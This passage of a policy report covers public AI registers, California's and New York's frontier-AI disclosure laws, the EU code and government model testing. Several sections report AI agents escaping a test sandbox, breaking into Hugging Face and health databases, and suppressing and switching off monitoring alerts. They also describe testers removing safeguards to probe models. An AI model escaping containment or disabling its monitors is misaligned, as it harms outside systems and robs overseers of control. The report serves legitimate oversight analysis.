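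The amendments also made it unclear when companies must register their systems. They postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They did not postpone the separate article on registration, which formally still applied from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*. But they did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so a company could argue that it has nothing to register until those rules apply.

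The database was not ready either. Henning (2026) reported in late July, in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, that the Commission would not open it until the second half of 2027. The Commission does have a website for it, *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, whose welcome text calls it the official database. But the page is also labelled "POC", presumably for "proof of concept", so the site is weak evidence that the database has opened.

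The EU register may fill slowly once it opens. The amended Act covers systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new dates, and those meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A recruitment tool that a company launched in 2026 and never redesigned might never appear in the register.

### What is missing, and why

A fact can be missing from a register because nobody registered the system, because the form has no field for the fact, or because an official left the field blank. Each cause needs a different fix, and three studies published in 2026 found examples of all of them.

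Unregistered systems are the hardest to count. Das and colleagues analysed every entry in Canada's register, recording what each disclosed about the software, the organisation around it and the discretion left to staff. They also counted missing information on these points as a finding. One researcher coded the entries first, and the group resolved disagreements by discussion but did not calculate how often coders agreed. Their counts are therefore more reliable than their interpretations of tone.

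Canada has more than 200 federal departments and agencies, but only 42 appear in the register. Some of the others may not use AI. The researchers also found no entry for Chinook, a tool that the immigration department uses to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. Chinook may be listed under another name, or it may be missing simply because the department has long maintained that the spreadsheet-based tool does not use AI.

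If so, the omission follows the rules, but applicants would want to know whether software shaped the decision, whatever technique it used. European law has a similar problem. Peljto and colleagues point out that the Commission's guidelines do not count logistic regression, a common statistical method for scoring people, as AI. A public body could rank welfare claimants with a simple formula and have nothing to register. The Dutch avoid some of this problem by registering algorithms rather than AI.

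Registers seem especially likely to omit sensitive uses. In Germany, Peljto and colleagues found no registered systems from the federal criminal police or the federal police, despite credible reports of AI in law enforcement. They also cite a study by Cath and Jansen (2022), which says the early registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki left out welfare-fraud detection and predictive policing.

Das and Guha tested the coverage of national registers by comparing them with lists compiled by other organisations. The British register had 133 entries and a Europe-wide list, Public Sector Tech Watch, had 135 for the UK, but the researchers could match only six. For the Netherlands they matched nine, from lists of 1,507 and 168. The overlap was much larger for Norway, where 48 of the 65 systems on the Europe-wide list were also in the national register. The researchers checked likely pairs by hand and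 accepted only clear matches, so they will have missed some systems listed under different names. The lists also define their subject differently. Even so, neither British list seems close to complete.

Few registers include the information that a person affected by a decision would need. Das and Guha collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries and sorted the information into 23 common fields. Every register had the system's name and the body responsible for it, and most had a description, the type of technology and the stage of development. But Das and Guha found a field for risks only in the Dutch and US registers, and one for the legal basis only in the French and Dutch ones. Only the French and US registers had a field for outside evaluation, and only the US register had one for appeals. These findings understate what Britain's register covers, since its template has questions on both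 risks and appeals.

The forms show little sign of becoming more alike. On average, two registers shared about half of all the fields that either used. Pairs launched within two years of each other were hardly more similar than other pairs, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Germany has no national register, but Lorenz (2025) designed one with a fuller form in a report published by AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group. As Peljto and colleagues describe it, the form has 30 fields, nine of them about risk. A public body would state its system's risk class under the AI Act, how it assessed the risks, which risks it found and what it did about them. It would also report the results of any assessment of data protection or fundamental rights. The register would keep old versions of each entry so that readers could see what a body had claimed at any time. Readers could send comments,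 and the organisers would hold workshops and citizens' forums to teach people how to use the register.

Lorenz's design has its own gaps. It uses a single field for both the data used to train a system and the data the system processes once in use, which makes bias harder to investigate. The register would also exclude systems still in development. She wanted to keep it relevant to the public, but this means people could not use it to object to a system before a public body started using it.

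Peljto and colleagues turned this design into checklists and applied them to two German websites, using only what any visitor can see. The federal administration's *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* ("marketplace of AI possibilities") described 115 active systems in May 2026 and 205 others in planning or retirement. *Plattform Lernende Systeme*, funded by the federal research ministry and focused on science and industry, listed 1,305 projects. Both sites recorded names, purposes and owners reasonably well, but neither let readers comment on a particular entry. The marketplace had fields for data protection impact assessments, but these were empty, without explanation, for every system the researchers analysed.

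This was a severe test for sites that were not designed to follow Lorenz's plan. One is largely a showcase for innovation, and the other, though officially a transparency register, mainly helps civil servants exchange knowledge and reuse software. The checklist also weights every item equally, so a missing logo counts as much as a missing assessment of fundamental rights. The empty fields are harder to excuse, because the form had a place for that information.

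The US inventory has the same problem on a larger scale. It has 21 of Das and Guha's 23 fields, more than any other register, but agencies had filled in only 55 percent of them on average. Argentina's register was 100 percent complete but has only five fields. Some of the US blanks may be legitimate, because certain questions apply only to systems with serious effects on people.

Completed fields may still contain very little information. About a quarter of Canadian entries do not specify their data, and others mention only "internal documents". Many describe tasks in which mistakes are inevitable, such as classifying or summarising documents, but do not mention mistakes. Few explain how staff learn to recognise mistakes, so readers usually cannot tell whether staff are trained to do so. Das and colleagues conclude that the register presents AI as reliable equipment and hides the human judgment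 needed to run it.

### One entry and three readers

The Canada Border Services Agency's entry for Fuzzy Search, also called SSAName3, illustrates these gaps. The system flags high-risk travellers and goods. Fuzzy matching finds records that are nearly the same, such as two spellings of one name, and the entry describes software that indexes, scores and ranks records across several datasets. The system draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other in the register. Das and colleagues consider it high-risk, with a high impact on people, but they found almost nothing in the register about how officers use its results.

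A traveller whom officers question every time she flies home could learn from the entry that the agency has such a system, what it is for and which banks of personal information it uses. Knowing the banks is useful because Canadian privacy law lets people ask to see what such a bank holds about them, although security files are often exempt. She could not learn from the entry whether the software flagged her, whether it confused her with someone else or how to get a mistake corrected. It also doesn't show whether a flag requires an officer to stop her or only suggests it.

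A journalist can do more, because he can compare entries. If he sorts the register by the number of information banks, this system ranks first. He can also see whose software it is from the developer and vendor fields. Both facts would help him write a precise freedom-of-information request. But he will not find how many people the system flags, how often it is wrong or what it costs, so his story would still depend on documents the agency might refuse to release.

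A regulator such as Canada's privacy commissioner can use the entry to decide which system to examine first, and can then demand documents that the public cannot see. The entry does not list the law that authorises the matching. A federal directive requires impact assessments for automated decision systems, but Das and colleagues found few completed ones in the register. They also cite a separate count, in which only 4 percent of 303 government tools had a publicly available assessment.

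If someone then discovered a fault in the software, the commissioner could search the register for other systems from the same vendor. A fault in a general-purpose model would be harder to trace. Microsoft is the vendor for 46 of the systems in the register, and the commissioner could not tell from the company's name alone which model each one runs on.

### Lists kept outside government

Most government registers list AI systems whether or not anything has gone wrong with them. Several other organisations collect information that the registers leave out, mainly from public sources.

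A non-profit group runs the AI Incident Database, which gathers reports of harm or near-harm involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, which editors review before publishing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has software that scans the news for similar events. Both collections depend heavily on what journalists notice, so they will probably record a chatbot that insults a celebrity within days but may never record a scoring error that wrongly cuts a few hundred people's benefits.

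The OECD also runs a reporting portal where developers publicly answer a standard set of questions about how they manage risk. The questions come from a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The portal resembles an official register, but each company describes its own conduct, and participation is voluntary, so a developer with something to hide can choose not to report.

Other lists cover the technology itself. Epoch AI maintains a database of several thousand models, with details such as training compute, size and data that its staff take from papers and announcements or estimate themselves. For the AI Agent Index, academic researchers compile information about agents from public documents and invite each developer to correct it. The 2025 edition covers 30 agents and finds that most developers publish little about safety tests of the agent itself. Outsiders can point out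 such gaps but cannot make developers fill them.

A state could require that information. It could also supply the number of places that use each system, which incident databases lack. Suppose that a database has ten reports about a benefits-scoring product used by 100 offices, and two about another used by four. The first product has more reports in total but only one for every ten offices, while the second has one for every two. This comparison requires a reasonably complete register of uses.

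In the EU, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents. Reports about systems that the AI Office supervises will go to that office, which must pass the information to national authorities. A legal requirement will not make every report prompt or honest, as late filings in the US clinical trials database show, and a company may be less candid when its report could lead to a fine. The state would still receive some reports that no journalist could have obtained.

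### What it takes for a register to be used

Kemper and Kolkman (2019), whom Peljto and colleagues cite, argued that transparency leads to accountability only if it has a critical audience. Nieuwenhuizen's research in the Netherlands supports this. Oversight bodies and watchdog groups told her that the register entries were of limited use, and only 5 percent of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. She recommends designing registers for these groups if the aim is outside scrutiny. That seems right, because few people on benefits will browse 1,507 entries, but a trade union or an equality body might, and it would want the legal basis and the test results more than a reader-friendly summary.

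These readers need to compare entries. Das and Guha suggest that every register share a small core: an identifier, the responsible body, the stage of development and the date of the last update. Governments could then add sections on topics such as risk and appeals. A register should also show whether missing information was never requested or was requested but not provided. A survey of EU registers that Peljto and colleagues cite goes further and recommends that public bodies justify any information they leave out. The shared core should also include the name of the underlying model.

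Completeness matters because readers draw conclusions from what is missing. If filing is compulsory and somebody checks, a missing entry means that the public body either does not use such a system or has broken a rule. Readers cannot draw either conclusion from a gap in a voluntary register. Auditors could check for systems that governments buy without much difficulty, by comparing the register with lists of software contracts. Systems that a department builds itself would be harder to find, and in Canada these make up 43 percent of the total.

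Officials also have to act when an entry is missing or alarming. Under the amended AI Act, authorities that protect fundamental rights can request documents from market regulators, which must obtain them from the company or public body if necessary. A government could go further with its own departments and refuse to pay for any system that is not in the register. A finance ministry could impose this rule through its ordinary control of spending, whereas Hadfield's proposal to ban businesses from using unregistered models would need legislation and inspectors.

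No register described here clearly meets all these conditions, which strengthens the charge that registers create only an appearance of accountability. Cath and Jansen call this "ethics theater" and argue that Amsterdam and Helsinki earned praise for openness by publishing mostly uncontroversial uses. Public bodies usually describe their own systems, and nobody has to verify what they write. Das and colleagues similarly complain that people in Canada can see that a system exists but get no help in challenging what it does.

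The best evidence against the charge comes from Nieuwenhuizen, who found that registering a system made Dutch civil servants consider whether it was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. This could do some good even if no member of the public read the entry. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could show that public bodies had changed or abandoned systems as a result.

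The critics have also made good use of the registers. Das and colleagues could identify the border system with 28 information banks, and measure the government's dependence on Microsoft, because Canada had published the data. Chinook's absence is noticeable only because there is now a list on which people expect to find it. The registers therefore already allow researchers some real scrutiny. The criticism is much more accurate for people subject to a decision, who usually cannot find out from a register whether a system affected their case or how to appeal.

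The greater danger is that a government will treat its register as a substitute for rules. Canada published its register after a proposed law on private-sector AI had stalled, and Das and colleagues see the register as a way to make up for that failure.

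## Laws that make developers publish and report

California and New York have passed rules for frontier developers, but most of the rules only require disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU has imposed comparable duties since August 2025. All three require developers to explain how they handle severe risks and to report serious incidents to the authorities. None of them requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

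New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have prohibited the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. She signed the bill in December after the legislature agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The new version, which she signed in March 2026, dropped the prohibition.

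### What developers must do

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative tracker's copy of the Californian act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later training by the same developer. The act places its heaviest duties on *large frontier developers*, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies both definitions.

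Both acts are about *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. Anthropic's draft federal bill uses the same figures.

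A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a second document for each new model by the day the model is released. It must give the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outsiders took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and keep the original for five years.

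Developers send other information only to the state. They must report *critical safety incidents*, of which the acts recognise four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

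Large developers also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. McKernon and colleagues' register would not cover these models.

California also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish an employee who tells the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the new protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower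 law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

Both acts also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives officials some power to act when what developers publish is inaccurate, which a filing requirement alone would not.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
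|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market; more duties above 10^25 FLOP |
| Public | Safety framework; report with each new model | The same, plus a list of registered developers | Summary of training data; summaries of the framework and model report where risk management requires them |
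| Only for the state | Incident reports; summaries on internal use | The same | Full framework and model report; incident reports; technical documents on request |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who handle critical safety risks | No provision | General EU whistleblower law |
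| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for not registering | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, sets out these duties in more detail. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

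Under the code, officials get more information than they do in California, but the public gets less. The AI Office receives the full framework and a detailed report on each model, while outsiders may get only summaries. Officials can therefore compare the developer's public claims with these documents, if they have the staff to read them.

The fines differ even more. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and 0.01 percent for a company with revenue of $10 billion. The EU could fine the larger company $300 million. Small frontier developers in California and New York must report incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to report.

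### New York's portal

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae, a Latin American news site. Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. The office in charge, DIGIT, is a new part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers.

To register, a developer files a statement giving its names, addresses, owners and three contacts. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, while a publicly traded company names only those who own at least half. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change. DIGIT publishes the list of registered developers without the contact details. The act does not require the statement to name the developer's models, although the office could ask for that. For now New York has a register of companies, which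 is closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea than to Hadfield's.

Under the act's registration rules, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This resembles a licence, except that the act gives DIGIT no grounds to reject a complete and truthful statement. If a developer never files one, DIGIT can, after a hearing, impose a penalty of $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 percent of revenue for even the smallest company affected. The attorney general might argue that a missing statement also counts as a missing document, which carries the larger fines. According to The Paypers, a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that do not register.

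Developers have less time to report incidents than in California. They must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so, which means they cannot put off reporting until an internal investigation ends. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too.

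The department's guidance makes summaries on internal use due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review. A summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April. The developer can propose a different schedule, but in New York the office has to agree to it, while in California the developer only has to choose a reasonable schedule and notify the state in writing.

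New York has also made provision for reviewing the filings. It charges large developers for DIGIT's running costs, so the office need not depend on the state budget for staff. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help to review safety frameworks. The state's attorney general announced a unit for AI enforcement on 17 November. DIGIT can also write rules that require further reports or publications. None of this has yet been tested on a real filing, but it addresses the shortage of expertise more seriously than the Californian act does.

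### Evidence on compliance

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the broadest measure of developers' openness, predates both state laws. In it, Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build their models and what happens after release. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The drop partly reflects tougher questions and a different group of companies, so it is weak evidence that any one developer became more secretive.

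The scores are a useful baseline but a poor test of compliance with SB 53, because a developer could comply fully and still score badly in the index. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models in use, and SB 53 requires almost nothing on those subjects.

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. According to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026), OpenAI published its framework, which the act requires, in May. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and give each risk a tier from one to three. Its later reports on a preview of GPT-5.6, on GPT-5.6 itself and on GPT-6 Astra gave no tier for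 any of the four risks.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This reply is stronger on cyberattacks than on loss of control. OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for cyberattacks under the older policy, but according to the Midas Project, that policy does not assess loss of control.

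SB 53 requires a developer to publish, with its model, a summary of the assessments it carries out under its framework. Unless OpenAI assessed loss of control somewhere else, it seems to have either left out a required summary or skipped the assessment, which would probably break its own framework. A court would have to read the framework closely to decide, and even three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

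### The attack on Hugging Face

Two months before the Midas Project's complaint, OpenAI lost control of some of its models. Hundreds of AI agents it was testing escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The attack is a good test of incident reporting because a model did almost exactly what legislators had feared, and nobody is known to have died.

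The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced the incident the next day. The California Attorney General's Office says in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the loss of control from Hugging Face. The state also alleges that the company had ignored or missed signs of escaping agents for weeks.

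If the attack had been reportable under all three regimes and the time had run from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July under New York's rule (not yet in force), until 25 July under the EU code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, and until 4 August in California. It made its public announcement before all three dates. A shorter deadline would have made no difference, because the delay came before OpenAI knew what had happened. Deadlines that start when the developer discovers an incident give a company with poor monitoring more time than one with good monitoring. New York's "reasonable belief" test would have helped a little if OpenAI's staff had seen enough in the earlier weeks to suspect an escape.

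SB 53 probably did not require a report. The attack does not appear to have killed or injured anyone, or to have caused anything near $1 billion in damage, which rules out the first three kinds of critical safety incident. The remaining kind involves a model deceiving its *developer*, but this attack was on another company. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A lawyer could argue that agents that escape a test environment are deceiving the people who built it, but could also argue that they only found a gap in its security.

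A later discovery fits the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If the agents did this by deception, it would meet the definition provided it also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether it did.

Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed a report on either event with California's Office of Emergency Services, because the act exempts such reports from the state's public records law. The office must publish anonymous, aggregated figures every year, starting in January 2027.

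California's attorney general had to seek out information about OpenAI himself. His office announced a formal investigation and then served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI says that it has dealt with the attorney general constructively and has published detailed technical and independent reports. Even if most of the 80 incidents were trivial, a reporting law is meant to collect such warnings, but SB 53's definitions would exclude any that injured nobody and involved no deception.

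According to the complaint, OpenAI and others found after the July attack that OpenAI's agents had also got into foreign government databases of sensitive health information. The June access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, fits that description. Neither American act treats a breach of medical privacy alone as a critical safety incident. Australian privacy law requires an organisation that holds personal records to report a serious breach. If the intruder exposed any records, the duty to report would have fallen on the portal's operator, who might not know that the intruder was an AI agent or whose agent it was.

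The EU code covers such cases better because it makes a serious cybersecurity breach linked to a model reportable even if nobody is hurt, and it mentions cyberattacks specifically. It is less clear how the code applies to a model not yet on the EU market, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. American legislators could fix most of this by requiring developers to report whenever a model enters an outside computer system without permission, whatever the damage.

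On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and offer broader remedies. SB 53 provides for a fine of up to $1 million per violation. In this suit, the state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

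Published promises are still central to the case. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people by claiming to test its models in secure, closely monitored environments, and that it broke its internal policies. The charge of deception would be much harder to make if the company had said nothing publicly about its safeguards.

### Compelled speech

Developers might challenge the disclosure laws under the First Amendment, which limits a government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Courts are fairly lenient when a business has to state plain facts about what it sells, following the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*. They are much stricter when a state makes a company give its opinion on a disputed subject. A report on a frontier model contains both plain facts, such as the model's release date, and judgments that are partly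 opinion, such as the chance that the model will help somebody build a biological weapon.

Developers' best arguments against these laws come from two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked part of a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might harm children, even though those assessments went only to the state. A frontier developer could argue that SB 53 likewise makes it write about hypothetical disasters, and that keeping some of what it writes confidential does not make the requirement lawful.

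California can make a decent case that SB 53 differs from the earlier laws, which pushed companies to judge other people's lawful speech or shield children from it. SB 53 concerns physical harm and large financial losses from the developer's own product, and a developer may conclude that its model poses no catastrophic risk. This argument is stronger for incident reports and test results, which are mostly factual, than for the framework, in which a company has to set out its approach to risks that experts still dispute. If a court struck down the framework duty, the duty to report incidents could survive, because the act lets each provision stand separately.

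xAI has already brought a similar claim against another Californian law, which makes developers publish a description of their training data. In its suit, filed at the end of December 2025, the company argued that the law compelled it to speak and took its trade secrets. SB 53 is less open to the second complaint because developers can redact trade secrets.

### Preemption

The federal government threatens these laws more than developers do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. On 11 December President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list objectionable state laws, including any whose disclosure duties might violate the First Amendment. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding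 and asked federal regulators to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace state ones. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026).

An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Only Congress can override one, either directly or through an agency it has authorized to do so. Without a new federal statute, the task force would have to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with an existing federal law or with the Constitution.

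One constitutional argument against these laws is that a state may not burden trade between the states too heavily. California's SB 53 is more exposed to this argument than New York's RAISE Act. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no such express limit and may reach companies elsewhere, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California regulate pork from pigs raised almost entirely in other states. After that decision, it looks difficult to challenge a law that mainly requires companies to provide documents.

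Both acts provide for future federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Each state can also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York would still get copies of the reports, but California might not. Without them, a state would find it hard to know when to investigate.

### Developers who set their own standards

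Even if the laws survive in court, developers will still write the standards they report against. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain what they do. A company could comply with the act by publishing a weak framework and following it, and still release a dangerous model.

The usual reply is that a published promise becomes enforceable. Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety policy mostly risked bad publicity, but now the attorney general can seek a fine. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies may choose their rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it". His group's complaint about OpenAI relies on this principle and consists almost entirely of comparing the company's promises with its later reports.

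It also shows the weakness of the reply. OpenAI is open to the charge because its framework was specific, with four named risks and three tiers for each. Had it promised only to "consider relevant risks as appropriate", the Midas Project would have had little to compare. A careful lawyer would therefore advise developers to promise less. A developer can also amend its framework if a commitment becomes inconvenient, release the model and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the amendment.

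New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, which is slightly stricter than California's requirement to describe how they "approach" it. DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to demand more information, but the act does not clearly let it decide how safe a model must be.

The EU code goes further by specifying some of the content. Its signatories must assess four risks, the same four that appear in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI probably wrote one document to satisfy several governments. If so, the EU code set the topics, OpenAI promised to address them, and California can now fine the company for breaking that promise. The EU's requirements may therefore improve disclosure in the United States, at least among developers who prefer a single framework.

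A state could do the same directly by listing the risks that every framework must address and requiring a result for each one. It would not have to settle what level of risk is acceptable, the question that makes licensing so hard, but it would still need someone to check the results. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to another California State Assembly analysis, but the legislature removed them. Illinois included audits in its own law, which takes effect at the start of 2027.

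## Government testing of models, and the staff it takes

Disclosure laws give officials only a developer's own account of its model. To check that account, the government has to test the model, and two public bodies already do such testing. Britain founded the first, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in November 2023. The United States set up an AI Safety Institute at about the same time inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

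### From agreement to report

Neither body can demand a model, so a test starts with an agreement with the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with CAISI in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, bringing the total to five large developers, not including Meta. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements also cover tests after release, and NIST did not give separate totals for tests before and after release.

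What testers can learn depends largely on which version of the model they get. If they use the public interface, as any customer would, and the model refuses a question about nerve agents, they cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. They can find out by testing a copy with its safeguards reduced or removed, which NIST reports that developers frequently supply. They then return to the normal version and try to get the same answers past its safeguards.

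Testers can do this second job faster with internal documents, because they know what defences they face. OpenAI gave UK AISI unpublished details of its safeguards against biological misuse, according to *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (OpenAI, 2025). It also switched off some layers of protection in the test accounts so that the testers could attack the others one at a time.

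The tasks range from exam questions to simulated break-ins. One of the simpler tests is DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed with CAISI and unveiled in October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or dangerous purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them could score well without having the ability being tested.

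Agents are harder to grade. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking exists will miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way, so somebody has to review every step. IFP, a Washington think tank that has estimated the cost of CAISI's work, describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find cases where the model solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty.

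Developers and officials bargain over how long testing may take. A draft White House order of May 2026 allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows 30 days.

The testers usually report to the developer first, which lets it fix faults before anyone exploits them. Developers often summarise the results in a *system card*, the technical document they publish with a new model. UK AISI also publishes some of its findings. CAISI did too until June 2026, when officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop while the administration carried out the new order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House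 also had CAISI take down the May announcement. CAISI kept testing for the government's own use but was still not publishing in November, so the American public now mostly has to rely on developers to disclose CAISI's findings.

### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but refused hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns. He signed a reduced version on 2 June. The Federal Register published the official text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

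It gave officials 60 days to produce two things. One was a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models qualify. The other was a voluntary framework, under which a developer can take three steps:

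1. It asks the government whether a model under development counts as covered.
2. It gives the government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. It works with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

The designation depends on what a model can do, regardless of how much computing power went into it. In principle, this covers small but capable models that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss. But the government has to test a model to find out whether it is covered, and the developer chooses whether to submit it. The benchmarks are also secret, so outsiders cannot check that the NSA held competitors to the same standard. They measure only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was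 poor at hacking would not be designated.

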